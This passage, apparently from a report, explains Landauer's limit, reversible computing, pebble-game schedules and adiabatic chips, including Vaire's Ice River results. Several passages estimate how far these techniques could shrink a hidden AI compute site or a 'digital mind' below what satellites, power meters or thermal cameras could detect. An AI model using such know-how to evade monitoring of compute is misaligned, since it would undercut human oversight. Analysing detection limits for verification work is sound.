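Norton also rejects the usual derivation, which gives a memory extra entropy because nobody knows which of its two states it is in. A molecule trapped in the left half of a box is there whether or not anyone knows it, and when the partition is removed, it expands irreversibly into the other half. This expansion must increase entropy, but the usual derivation gives an entropy of k ln 2 both before and after it. Norton therefore attributes the entropy created in erasure to the removal of the partition. He still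 arrives at a minimum heat of kT ln 2 if a single procedure has to erase either state and leave no trace of it in the surroundings.

The two accounts differ over predictable bits. If a bit is 0 nine times out of ten, the usual theory allows erasure to release an average of only about 0.33 kT of heat, because there is less information to lose. Norton thinks the minimum stays at kT ln 2, and he knows of no procedure that achieves the lower figure without breaking one of his conditions.

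Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, answers the point about fluctuations with a proof that allows for them. It concerns the average over many runs. If δ₀ and δ₁ are the average entropy costs of erasing a 0 and a 1 by the same procedure, then

*e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1*

The figure for erasing a zero could be as low as 0.1k, but the figure for erasing a one would then be at least 2.35k. If the two are equal, each is at least k ln 2. Myrvold also shows that the average heat can come as close to the limit as one likes if the machine changes the forces on the memory slowly enough. Single runs may differ greatly from the average, as they did in the bead experiments, where some released less heat than the limit. Myrvold agrees with the philosophers James Ladyman and Katie Robertson, who argued in 2014 that Norton had not established his conclusion.

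The experiments support Myrvold for the bead itself, since the average energy needed to erase a bit did approach 0.7 kT. But that figure excludes the energy used by the laser, the camera and the computer, and Myrvold's proof likewise treats whatever applies the forces as outside the system. Norton could reply that the controls need to move reliably too. Neither the proof nor the experiments show how much energy that takes.

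An older objection from Norton and John Earman concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules to get around the second law. Physicists often say that the demon fails because it must erase its memory. Earman and Norton replied that Landauer's principle depends on the second law, so it cannot provide an independent defense of that law. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Charles Bennett, who developed reversible computing at IBM, considered this the objection with the most merit. The objection does not affect how much heat a computer releases.

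The dispute makes little difference to today's chips. The extra dissipation Norton argues for grows only with the logarithm of the odds of success, so even near-certain success would take tens of kT, while a chip dissipates hundreds of thousands of kT each time it switches. The dispute matters more for reversible computers, which are supposed to dissipate less than kT per step. If Norton is right, they either cannot do this or can do it only on a scale much larger than single molecules, where a fixed amount of heat, tens of kT, could cover many bits at once.

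### What a transistor circuit spends

Nearly all chips use CMOS, a way of building logic from pairs of transistors that connect each wire either to the power supply or to ground. The wire and the transistors it controls store charge, so together they act as a capacitor. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0.

To write a 1, the circuit connects a capacitor of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V. The supply delivers a charge of CV at the full voltage, so it provides CV² of energy. The capacitor stores only half of this, ½CV², and the other half turns into heat in the transistor. Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS* that neither a wider transistor nor a slower input signal changes this. To write a 0, the circuit connects the capacitor to ground, and the stored half becomes heat as well. Writing a 1 and then a 0 therefore turns CV² of energy into heat. A supply whose voltage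 rose gradually could avoid most of the loss, but ordinary chips run on a constant voltage.

Thornton puts the energy of CMOS switching at about six orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit, or roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules at room temperature. At 0.7 volts, a typical supply for a recent chip, the switching energy CV² reaches that value when the capacitance C is about 6 femtofarads (6 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads). The input of one small transistor contributes only about 0.1 femtofarads, and wire on a chip adds around 0.2 per micrometre. Thornton's figure would therefore fit a circuit that drives about 30 micrometres of wire, with most of the energy going into charging the wire.

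Some earlier estimates of the gap were much smaller. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues put it at a factor of about 1,000 in 2012, and Jun and colleagues gave about 1,000 kT as the lowest energy for switching. These figures look too low for a working circuit, because at 0.7 volts, 1,000 kT would charge less than a tenth of the capacitance of one small transistor. The 2012 paper also cited predictions that chips would reach Landauer's limit within a couple of decades. Most of that time has passed, and by Thornton's estimate nearly all of the gap remains.

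The gap is even wider for a whole arithmetic operation, which takes an H100-class chip around 10⁻¹² joules, about 350 million times the limit for one bit. At Thornton's figure, that is enough energy for about 350 switching events. An operation takes many events because a multiplication involves many bits and the chip also has to move data. Designers can reduce the number of events, for instance by using numbers with fewer digits, without reducing the energy each event uses.

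### How far ordinary chips could still improve

Ordinary circuits cannot go all the way down to the limit, because a signal of 0.7 kT would be lost in thermal noise. The bead shows how quickly reliability improves with energy. Its average time between accidental hops was roughly

*t ≈ t₀ e^(E/kT)*

where E is the height of the barrier and t₀ was about one second. A barrier of 2.2 kT held the bead for about 10 seconds and one of 8 kT for about 3,000.

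A chip needs a much lower chance of error. One with 10¹¹ transistors, each switching a billion times a second, has about 3 × 10²⁷ switching events a year. If the chance of a thermal error in each event is e^(−E/kT), keeping the expected number of errors below one a year takes a signal energy E of about 63 kT, or 90 times Landauer's limit. An ordinary circuit turns all of its signal energy into heat, so this is a rough minimum for irreversible chips this reliable. Designs that detect and correct errors could go somewhat lower, but they need extra circuitry.

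The floor is about 11,000 times below Thornton's figure. If ordinary chips could reach it and nothing else about them changed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 1 kilowatt instead of 10 megawatts.

They are very unlikely to get that far. Lowering the voltage is the most effective way to reduce CV², but transistors need a certain voltage to switch off properly. At room temperature, the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off grows about tenfold for every 60 millivolts that designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. If they still managed to halve the supply voltage to 0.35 volts, the energy would fall by a factor of four. To get the rest of the way, they would have to cut the capacitance to that of about 10 nanometres of wire, which is shorter than many transistors. Even a tenfold cut in capacitance would be ambitious. Combined with the halved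 voltage, it would reduce the heat by a factor of 40, and the 10-megawatt site would draw 250 kilowatts.

Thumann and Soloveichik cite a finding by Jonathan Koomey and colleagues that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every one and a half years for more than six decades. At that pace, a reduction by a factor of 40 would take eight years and one by a factor of 11,000 about 20. Frank, however, expected the trend to end. He wrote in 2018 that transistors could keep shrinking for perhaps ten more years at best, because leakage and thermal noise both get worse as they shrink. He also argued that any other irreversible technology could beat the last generation of CMOS by only a modest factor.

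Even a fortyfold reduction, without reversible computing, would put the site far below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably find. But a circuit would have to recover its signal energy to get below the floor of about 63 kT, and it would also have to stop erasing information to get below kT ln 2.

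## Computing without erasing information

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer argued that a useful computer must erase information, because it inevitably contains devices whose input cannot be determined from their output. If he had been right, computation would have to release at least kT ln 2 of heat per lost bit. He had embedded an AND gate in a larger gate that loses no information, as Thomsen recounts in *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2012), but he assumed that the machine would later have to delete the inputs that the larger gate saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that the machine could clear them by uncomputation, though this takes extra steps and memory.

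### A gate that loses nothing

An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible inputs give the same output:

| A | B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Toffoli gate, which takes its name from the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, has as many outputs as inputs. It passes A and B through unchanged and flips C only if A and B are both 1:

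| A, B, C in | A, B, C out |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Each of the eight combinations appears exactly once in the right-hand column, so each output determines its input. A second Toffoli gate after the first restores the original bits, because flipping C twice changes nothing.

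The third output of a Toffoli gate is A AND B when its third input, C, starts at 0, and A NAND B when C starts at 1. Since any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates, it can also be built from Toffoli gates with some inputs preset to 0 or 1. Toffoli (1980) proved in *Reversible Computing* that every function of a finite number of bits can be computed by an invertible function with some inputs preset. The circuit also produces leftover bits, which he called garbage. If it uses a new Toffoli gate for each AND, it ends up with about as many leftover bits as gates, and erasing them would release most of the heat that the reversible design was meant to avoid.

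Toffoli proposed handling garbage across the whole circuit instead of at each gate. In ideal hardware, heat would then arise only where the circuit connects to ordinary equipment, in an amount at most proportional to the number of input and output lines. A chip with a billion gates and a thousand such lines would lose information in at most a thousand places.

### Compute, copy, uncompute

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, gave a method for clearing garbage that works for any program that finishes. The machine runs the program while keeping a history of everything it would otherwise lose. It then copies the answer to a blank part of its memory and runs the program backwards until the history is blank again. The copy is needed because the backward run also undoes the original answer.

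Suppose a circuit has to find out whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. It has two scratch lines, h₁ and h₂, and a line for the answer, all of which start at 0. If the three inputs are 1, the lines change like this:

| Step | a, b, c | h₁ | h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute h₁ = a AND b | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute h₂ = h₁ AND c | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
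| Copy h₂ to the answer line | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute h₂ from h₁ and c | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncompute h₁ from a and b | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scratch lines end up blank and ready for reuse, although no step erased them. An erasing circuit would force h₁ to 0 regardless of its value. Here a Toffoli gate returns h₁ to 0 because a and b still have the values from which h₁ was computed. If a had changed to 0 in the meantime, h₁ would have stayed at 1. Hanson's maze robot had the same problem.

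Bennett proved his result for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape and can run any program. The reversible version takes about twice as many steps, plus the time to copy the answer. It still holds its input at the end, which is usually necessary because several inputs may lead to the same answer. The machine can clear the input too if another program can compute it from the answer, as dividing by three undoes multiplying by three.

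The history must also record the order in which the instructions ran. Otherwise, when two branches of a program meet at the same instruction, the machine has no record of which branch it came from. Bennett argues in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* that merging branches in this way is as irreversible as erasing a bit, and that some proposed ways around Landauer's limit overlook it.

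The main drawback of the recipe is the memory it needs. A program of a trillion steps may fill a trillion history records before the machine can start clearing them. Li, Tromp and Vitányi point out in *Analysis of Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* that only steps that lose information need a record, and in many programs these are a small share of the steps. Bennett reduced the memory needed by dividing the job into segments. After each segment, the machine clears the detailed history and keeps only a copy of its complete state. The saved states form a coarser history, which the machine clears at the end by running the whole series backwards.

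For a job of n steps whose state fills s units of memory, this method reduces the temporary storage from about n units to 2√(ns). With a trillion steps and a state of a million units, the storage falls from a trillion units to two billion. In exchange, the machine carries out every original step four times instead of twice.

### A game of saved states

In 1989 Bennett extended the idea by dividing the segments into smaller segments, in as many layers as the programmer chooses. Researchers model this method as a game played with pebbles on a row of numbered squares. A pebble on square 5 means the machine holds a copy of its complete state after step 5, where a step is any fixed stretch of the program. Square 0 represents the input and always stays occupied. The player may place or remove a pebble only if the square before it is occupied, because the machine needs state 4 both to compute state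 5 and to uncompute it. The player wins when only square 0 and the last square are occupied.

With room for three saved states, the machine can advance four steps in nine moves:

| Move | States held afterwards |
|---|---|
| Compute 1 | 1 |
| Compute 2 | 1, 2 |
| Uncompute 1 | 2 |
| Compute 3 | 2, 3 |
| Compute 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Uncompute 3 | 2, 4 |
| Compute 1 again | 1, 2, 4 |
| Uncompute 2 | 1, 4 |
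| Uncompute 1 | 4 |

The machine computes state 1 twice because it needs state 1 to remove state 2. With room for four saved states, it could keep all of them and remove them in reverse order, which would take seven moves.

Knill (1995), in *An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game*, worked out the fewest moves needed to advance any distance with any amount of memory. Advancing 64 steps takes 127 moves with 64 saved states, 231 with 12 and 531 with seven, and is impossible with six. A machine that never erases anything and has room for S saved states can advance at most 2^(S−1) steps and finish with only the last state saved. Each additional saved state doubles this range, but reaching the end of the doubled range takes nearly three times as many moves.

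If Bennett's method divides each stretch into k parts and uses h layers, it covers k^h steps in (2k − 1)^h moves, with h(k − 1) + 1 saved states. A year contains about 32 billion milliseconds. If each step covers one of them, the method offers these choices:

| Layers | Saved states | Moves per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 billion | 2 |
| 2 | 355,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 9,481 | 8 |
| 5 | 626 | 31 |
| 35 | 36 | 1.5 million |

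A machine could therefore compute for a year without erasing anything or storing a year of history. The three-layer version needs about 3 million times fewer saved states than the single-layer version and only four times as many moves.

A reversible simulation of an ordinary program need not follow the rules of this game, although Li and colleagues had conjectured that every such simulation essentially does. According to Thomsen, reversible computers can solve the same problems as ordinary ones in the same amount of memory, up to a constant factor. But the simplest way to do this can take exponentially longer, so the game is still a better guide to practical machines.

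### When erasing is cheaper

Li and colleagues also allowed the player a few erasures, which in the game means lifting a pebble when the square before it is empty. This saves memory because the machine can hold one state, advance reversibly to a later one, clear everything in between and then erase the earlier state. It has to make these erasures at set moments during the run and cannot leave them all until the end, because it needs the space sooner.

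Their analysis counted erasures as the only energy cost, although reversible moves at a finite speed cost energy too. Thumann and Soloveichik therefore gave both operations a price in their October 2026 paper and looked for the cheapest schedule. The result depends on the ratio

*λ = energy to erase one saved state ÷ energy of one reversible move*

If a reversible move costs 1 unit, an erasure costs λ. To find the lowest cost C(n, S) of advancing n steps with S saved states, they chose an intermediate state m. The machine first reaches m, then continues from m to n with one fewer saved state available, and finally gets rid of m in whichever way is cheaper:

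*C(n, S) = min over m of [C(m, S) + C(n − m, S − 1) + min(F(m, S − 1), λ)]*

F is Knill's minimum number of reversible moves. Thumann and Soloveichik proved that no schedule uses fewer moves, even if it alternates between the work before m and the work after it.

If λ is below 1, an erasure uses less energy than a single reversible move, so the machine should erase each old state as soon as it has computed the next one. It then needs room for only two saved states, and more memory would not reduce its energy use.

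Above λ = 1, the cheapest long schedule repeats one pattern. The machine holds a starting state, advances B steps reversibly, clears the states in between and then erases the starting state once. The cost per step is

*(F(B, S − 1) + λ) / B*

The starting state takes up one of the S places, so the reversible part has the other S − 1 and can cover at most 2^(S−2) steps.

One of their examples has S = 4 and λ = 8. With the starting state in one place, the other three are enough for the nine-move sequence above. Nine moves and one erasure cost 9 + 8 = 17 units and advance the machine four steps, which is 17/4 = 4.25 units per step. If the machine always erased, each step would take one move and one erasure and cost 9 units. The same formula gives the cost of shorter blocks and of cheaper erasures:

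| Steps per erasure | Reversible moves | Cost per step, λ = 0.5 | Cost per step, λ = 2 | Cost per step, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | **1.50** | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.83 | **2.33** | 4.33 |
| 4 | 9 | 2.38 | 2.75 | **4.25** |

The fourth step adds four moves because the machine must recompute state 1, so it saves energy only if λ is above 7. Thumann and Soloveichik found that with eight saved states and λ = 5, a schedule that minimizes erasures can use more energy than one that erases everything.

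Extra memory helps most when erasing takes much more energy than computing. At λ = 50, always erasing uses 51 units of energy per step. The best schedule uses 14.75 with four saved states and about 5.6 with eight, which allow blocks of 22 steps. Extra memory can't reduce energy use by the full factor of λ, because even with unlimited memory the machine has to compute almost every state once and uncompute it once, which takes more than 2 units per step. The reduction compared with always erasing is therefore less than a factor of (λ + 1)/2, and a thousandfold reduction would require a λ of about 2,000 or more.

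The value of λ depends partly on the clock. In Thumann and Soloveichik's model, a slower clock can reduce the energy of a reversible move almost to zero, but not that of an erasure, so it raises λ and favours longer reversible blocks. As the clock slows further and further, the heat per step approaches

*(Landauer's limit for one saved state) / 2^(S−2)*

This takes a quarter of the energy of erasing a state at every step with four saved states, and about a thousandth with 12. The energy never reaches zero, so a machine that runs indefinitely with limited memory has to keep erasing occasionally, however slowly it works.

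A deadline makes erasure more attractive, because every extra reversible move leaves less time for the others. Doubling the number of reversible moves quadruples the energy they lose, since there are twice as many and each must run twice as fast, which doubles its loss.

The model leaves out the energy needed for storage, wiring and the clock, which would add to these figures. It also assumes that the machine erases each saved state without using related data it still holds, and that the program is an ordinary one that loses information as it runs. Programs and circuits designed to be reversible from the start could do better. Thomsen designed arithmetic circuits and a small processor that produce no garbage, although he found that avoiding garbage often meant rethinking the problem as well as the solution.

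### A mind that runs for years

Bennett's method needs a program that finishes, because otherwise the machine keeps recording its history and never reaches the point where it can run backward. Li and colleagues give the example of a computer's operating system, which interacts with the outside world and in principle runs forever. A digital mind would be another example. It could still run in blocks, with its state at the end of each block serving as the answer, but it would then have to erase an old state from time to time or store more and more of them.

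The mind could avoid erasing the intermediate results of its thinking, as long as the computer kept the state and the input from which that thinking began. It could also avoid erasing duplicates, since a machine can use one of two identical copies to cancel the other. Bennett found an example of this in living cells. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA can also run in reverse, checking each unit of the RNA against the DNA before removing it. Cells normally rely on other enzymes that break RNA down without checking, which dissipates an extra kT ln 4 of energy per unit because there are four kinds of unit. Bennett concluded that speed and flexibility are apparently worth the extra energy to a cell. An operator who wanted a fast and responsive mind might also accept using more energy.

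Sensory input is harder to clear because the computer did not produce it. Bennett (1982) pointed out that a machine can in principle make a measurement reversibly, but erasing the record to make room for the next one is irreversible. A mind could cancel whatever it can predict from the data it keeps, such as the view of an unchanged wall. It can only postpone erasing the rest by storing it. It would need to keep at least the recent records anyway, because the computer cannot uncompute an hour of thought without the input that went into it.

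The minimum energy needed to forget something depends on what else the computer has kept. If a digital mind forgets the sum of two numbers but still has the numbers, the computer can uncompute the sum without erasing information. If the mind forgets a conversation and no other trace of it remains, the computer has to erase the record. Moving the record to an archive only delays the erasure.

Nobody knows how large a digital mind would be or how much input it would need, so any estimate of the storage rests on assumptions. Suppose a mind takes in 10 million unpredictable bits per second and its complete state is 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes). Suppose also that its computer, if it ran in the ordinary way, would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and erase 100 bits of intermediate results in each, for a total of 10¹⁷ bits per second.

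A year of input would then take up about 39 terabytes, which fits on two large hard disks. If the computer erased the input as it arrived, it would release about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts of heat at Landauer's limit. Even at 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit, Thornton's figure for ordinary switching, it would release only 30 billionths of a watt. The mind would need ever more storage to avoid this heat forever, but no monitoring method could detect so little heat.

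The intermediate results are a much bigger problem. A full history of them would grow by 12.5 petabytes a second and fill about 13 billion 30-terabyte disks in a year. Erasing the results instead would release 300 watts of heat at Thornton's figure, so the operator would have to uncompute them.

With one-millisecond steps and three layers, Bennett's method could run for an hour between erasures using 461 saved states, including the starting state. Complete copies would occupy 58 petabytes, or about 1,900 disks, but neighbouring states would have much in common, so the operator might store only the differences. Unless additional hardware cleared the old states, the mind would also have to pause while the computer cleared them, and would fall behind the outside world.

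Erasing one complete state an hour would release less than a thousandth of a watt on average, even at Thornton's figure. Nearly all the remaining heat would come from the reversible moves, about eight per step, so the total would depend on how little energy a real circuit can lose in each move.

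## Adiabatic chips that recover their energy

Running a reversible program on an ordinary chip saves almost no energy. An ordinary chip turns about CV² into heat whenever it writes a 1 and then a 0 to a wire, even if the logic erases nothing. That is roughly a million times Landauer's limit, so avoiding every erasure would reduce the heat by about one part in a million. The program's extra steps would add far more heat than that. To save more, engineers have to change how the chip charges its wires, using adiabatic switching to raise and lower voltages gradually so that most of the energy flows back to the power supply.

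### Charging a wire gradually

The heat from charging a wire equals the charge that flows multiplied by the voltage it drops through. In an ordinary chip, a charge of CV drops through an average of ½V, which gives the usual loss of ½CV².

An adiabatic supply starts at zero and rises steadily to V over a time t, and the wire's voltage follows just behind. The charge now takes the whole time t to arrive, so the current is CV/t. If the path has a resistance R, the voltage drop is

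*drop = current × resistance = (CV/t) × R = (RC/t)V*

and the heat is

*charge × drop = CV × (RC/t)V = (RC/t)CV²*

Doubling the charging time therefore halves the heat. The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the wire takes to respond to a change in the supply. For a steady rise of any length, the heat is

*(RC/t)CV² × [1 − (RC/t)(1 − e^(−t/RC))]*

As t shrinks to zero, this approaches the ordinary loss of ½CV².

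| Charging time | Heat as a share of CV² | Reduction compared with ordinary charging |
|---|---|---|
| RC | 37% | 1.4-fold |
| 10 RC | 9% | 5.6-fold |
| 100 RC | 1% | 50-fold |
| 1,000 RC | 0.1% | 500-fold |

Thornton models a transistor with a resistance of 10,000 ohms and an input capacitance of 1.7 femtofarads, which gives an RC of 17 picoseconds. Charging over 1,000 RC would then take 17 nanoseconds, or 34 clock cycles of an ordinary 2-gigahertz chip. The loss would still be about 700 times Landauer's limit, so thermodynamics would allow further savings.

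Recovering a wire's energy is harder than supplying it gradually. To discharge a wire without waste, the circuit has to connect it to a supply line at the same voltage and then lower that line's voltage. A wire holding a 1 must be connected differently from a wire holding a 0, and the circuit can do this only if other wires still hold data that determine the bit. Uncomputation has the same requirement. If the data are gone, the circuit has to force the wire to a fixed voltage and lose the wire's energy. Thornton points out that erasing a bit in an adiabatic gate therefore dissipates the energy of a full CV² discharge, not kT ln 2. This makes reversible logic useful even in chips that operate far above Landauer's limit.

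A circuit can also lose energy through badly timed switching. Frank, Brocato and colleagues (2020) set out the rules for avoiding this in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS*. A transistor must not turn on while there is a voltage across it, or turn off while current flows through it. The circuit cannot use diodes, because they always drop some voltage. The supply voltage must also hold steady for a time after each rise and fall, so that transistors can switch while no current flows. If a wire's voltage has drifted by ΔV when the circuit reconnects it, ½C(ΔV)² of energy immediately turns into heat.

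Many circuits that engineers call adiabatic break one of these rules to save transistors. In a common style called ECRL, the transistors stop conducting before the wire has fully discharged. By Thornton's figures, this wastes about a tenth of the switching energy in every cycle, and slowing the clock doesn't reduce the loss.

### Leakage and the minimum loss

A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through. This leakage turns energy into heat for as long as the circuit holds a voltage, so a slower circuit leaks more in each operation. If the leakage power is P, the total loss is

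*E(t) = (RC/t)CV² + Pt*

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises, so there is a best charging time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*t = √(RC × CV² / P)*

At that point the two losses are equal, and their sum is 2√(RC × CV² × P). Running the circuit slower would increase the heat.

Frank and Shukla put this in a form that covers other adiabatic technologies too. They compare the relaxation time τr, which a circuit takes to settle after a change, with the equilibration time τe, over which a stored signal leaks away if nothing maintains it. In a transistor circuit these are roughly the capacitance multiplied by the resistance of a transistor when it is on and when it is off. With small constants absorbed into the two times, the best result is

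*least share of signal energy lost per cycle = 2√(τr/τe)*

and the circuit reaches it when each transition takes √(τr × τe).

If a transistor's resistance is a million times higher when it is off than when it is on, the circuit loses at least 0.2% of its signal energy in each cycle, and reaching that minimum requires each transition to last 1,000 relaxation times. Because the minimum loss falls only with the square root of the resistance ratio, cutting it by another factor of ten requires a ratio 100 times larger and transitions ten times slower.

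The transistors in fast processors leak too much for adiabatic chips. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) assumes for planning purposes that leakage accounts for a fifth of an ordinary chip's power. Running the same transistors ten times more slowly would make the leakage per operation ten times greater, which is twice the energy the whole operation used to take. An adiabatic chip therefore needs transistors that leak much less. Frank and Shukla suggest higher threshold voltages, thicker insulation, purer materials and lower temperatures, and they see no fundamental reason why the ratio of the two resistances could not keep growing. They also say that finding the cheapest way to manufacture such transistors is not simple.

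Other kinds of hardware might do better than transistors. Frank and Shukla describe a design for logic made of molecular rods, in which simulated joints lost about 70,000 times less energy than Landauer's limit at 100 megahertz. Nobody can manufacture it yet. Quantum-dot cellular automata store bits in the positions of single electrons. Theoretical work suggests that their energy loss could fall exponentially as they run more slowly, so the square-root rule would not apply.

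### Energy that circulates without becoming heat

The power supply has to produce the gradually changing voltages and take energy back. If it made them from a constant voltage with ordinary transistors, it would waste about as much energy as the logic saved. Engineers therefore use a resonator, which pairs the capacitance of the chip's wires with an inductor, usually a coil. As the wires discharge, their current builds up a magnetic field in the coil. As the field collapses, it keeps the current flowing, which charges wires again. Energy moves back and forth between the wires and the coil, much as it alternates between height and motion in a child's swing, and the supply only has to replace what is lost in each cycle.

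Frank and Shukla measure the quality of such a supply by

*Q = peak energy stored on the logic wires / energy the resonator loses per cycle*

The share of signal energy lost in each cycle is then roughly the share lost in the logic plus 1/Q. If the logic loses 0.2% and the resonator has a Q of 10, the total loss is 10.2%, and lossless logic would only reduce it to 10%.

A simple resonator produces a smooth wave without the flat tops and bottoms that the switching rules require. Frank and Shukla want resonators that produce flatter waves, but DeBenedictis found in simulations that smooth waves were about as efficient.

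DeBenedictis notes that an adiabatic chip moves about as much energy through its wires as the ordinary chip it replaces. In one of his examples, an ordinary chip uses 100 watts at 1 volt and 1 gigahertz. Its effective capacitance is 0.2 microfarads, so it stores a tenth of a microjoule, which it turns into heat a billion times a second. If a resonator returned 90% of the energy in each cycle, the same tenth of a microjoule would still move back and forth, but the chip would need only 10 watts from outside.

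The same 10 watts would be the only heat released. Once the resonator has started, the circulating energy never passes through the mains cable, and the amount stored is far too small to affect a building's energy balance. An inspector with a power meter or thermal camera could therefore measure only the losses, however much energy was moving inside the chips.

### Test chips since the 1990s

DeBenedictis recounts that in 1984 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended using reversible logic to save energy. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later paid for a test chip.

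Frank, Brocato and colleagues credit Saed Younis and Thomas Knight, of MIT, with the first fully adiabatic design for general CMOS logic, in 1993. Parts of that circuit were disconnected from any supply for some of the cycle, so their voltages could drift. In 1994 Younis described a version that mostly fixed this, but it needed 24 gradual transitions per clock cycle. By the end of the decade the MIT group had made several reversible chips, including a small processor called Pendulum. In 2020 Frank and colleagues reduced the transitions to eight in a design called S2LAL. They argued that it could be more energy-efficient than any other known semiconductor logic if it were made with very low leakage, but they had no measurements from a chip.

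DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips performed as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. He mainly blames the inductors. He calculated a Q of about 6 for an on-chip coil made from a zigzag copper wire and 13 for a spiral. These are upper limits on the energy saving, because he assumed the logic loses nothing and ignored interference from neighbouring components.

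His calculation gives good reason to doubt that copper coils on a chip could ever bring hundredfold savings. It explains past failures less well, because by his own account one of the earlier programmes used a tiny mechanical resonator and the rest used inductors outside the chip. He lists other problems that critics have raised, including leakage, larger circuits, lower throughput and immature design tools. Any of these could have discouraged investors while ordinary chips were still improving quickly.

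### What Vaire has measured

The London company Vaire tested a chip called Ice River in 2025. It has a resonator and logic on a single piece of silicon, made with an ordinary 22-nanometre process. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, the chip handled data at 500 megahertz and achieved an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder circuit.

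A factor of 1 means that the chip saves nothing overall. If a circuit would use an energy E without recovery, a factor F means that it uses E/F, so

*saving = 1 − 1/F*

For the adder, this is 1 − 1/1.41 = 0.29, or 29% less energy, which agrees with the figure of about 30% in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. The capacitor array saved 44%, but it does no computing and mainly tests the resonator. Both results fall short of Vaire's earlier claim, reported by Fortune (2025) in May, that initial tests showed it could halve the electricity needed for many computations.

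The 29% probably doesn't mean that Ice River's adder uses less energy than the best ordinary adder. Hannah Earley of Vaire told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised. The second chip would concentrate on logic and aim for competitive power, performance and area, so the first presumably wasn't competitive on them. Ice River mainly shows that a resonator and working logic on the same chip can save more energy than the resonator wastes.

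A saving of 29% would make little difference to detection. If it applied to all the electricity at a 10-megawatt site, the site would still draw 7.1 megawatts.

Vaire's long-term goal is a gain of about 4,000-fold, which would cut the same site's power use to 2.5 kilowatts, less than an ordinary house in Al-Wafra uses. The company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to the science journalist Matt von Hippel, and AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing* describes a route to production this decade. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Raising the gain from 1.41 to 4,000 in that time would require doubling it about every 16 months, slightly faster than ordinary computers improved during their best decades.

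A gain of that size is physically possible, but the chip would have to run slowly and use a resonator with very low losses. By Frank and Shukla's formula, a transistor circuit that loses only one four-thousandth of its signal energy per cycle needs an equilibration time 64 million times its relaxation time. Each transition then takes 8,000 relaxation times, or 0.14 microseconds with Thornton's value of 17 picoseconds for the relaxation time. A design with eight transitions per cycle, like S2LAL, would run at just under 1 megahertz, about 550 times slower than Ice River, so its operator would need many more chips to do the same work. The resonator would also need a Q well above 4,000, hundreds of times higher than DeBenedictis's estimate for copper spirals. Faster transistors and lower voltages could ease these requirements, and Vaire may be counting on both.

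Vaire does not appear to have published results from its second chip. The four most recent articles on its website, dated January to September 2026, are a podcast, two pieces about the technology and news of an award for Earley, and none of their titles mentions a new measurement. Michael Frank, whose theoretical work underlies much of the case for adiabatic chips, now works for the company, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. His move gives Vaire unusual expertise, but it also means that the person best placed to assess the company's progress is no longer independent of it.

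### Converting ordinary designs

Engineers have mostly laid out adiabatic circuits by hand, which would be impractical for a chip with billions of transistors. In August 2026, Thornton released a program called RENESIS to automate the work. It converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible adiabatic one in any of eight styles. The program checks that each proposed change preserves the function the circuit computes, and accepts the change only if one of two energy estimates improves and the other does not get worse.

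RENESIS's results come from calculations and circuit simulations, since Thornton has not built a chip with it. On 20 test circuits, its designs moved a median of 9.6% as much energy per cycle as designs made with an older conversion method. The older method also produces adiabatic circuits, so this result does not show a tenfold saving over today's chips. Against a stronger adiabatic baseline, the median was 88.5%, and RENESIS's designs moved less energy on 14 of the 20 circuits. These percentages measure circulating energy, only part of which becomes heat, and leave out the energy for driving each circuit's inputs, a median of 70% of the total.

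Thornton also tried the designs in ordinary CMOS, where the RENESIS versions instead used a median of 89% more energy than those made with the older method. A design that suits energy recovery can thus be inefficient on a chip that doesn't recover its energy.

The heat simulations are more informative about how much energy adiabatic circuits could save. In a six-gate circuit, the loss fell almost in inverse proportion to the charging time over a roughly hundredfold range, as the theory predicts. In two deeper circuits, the loss stopped falling at about 6% of the energy that circulated. Thornton ruled out one numerical cause and suspects that some transistors switch off before the wires they control have returned all their charge, but has not confirmed this.

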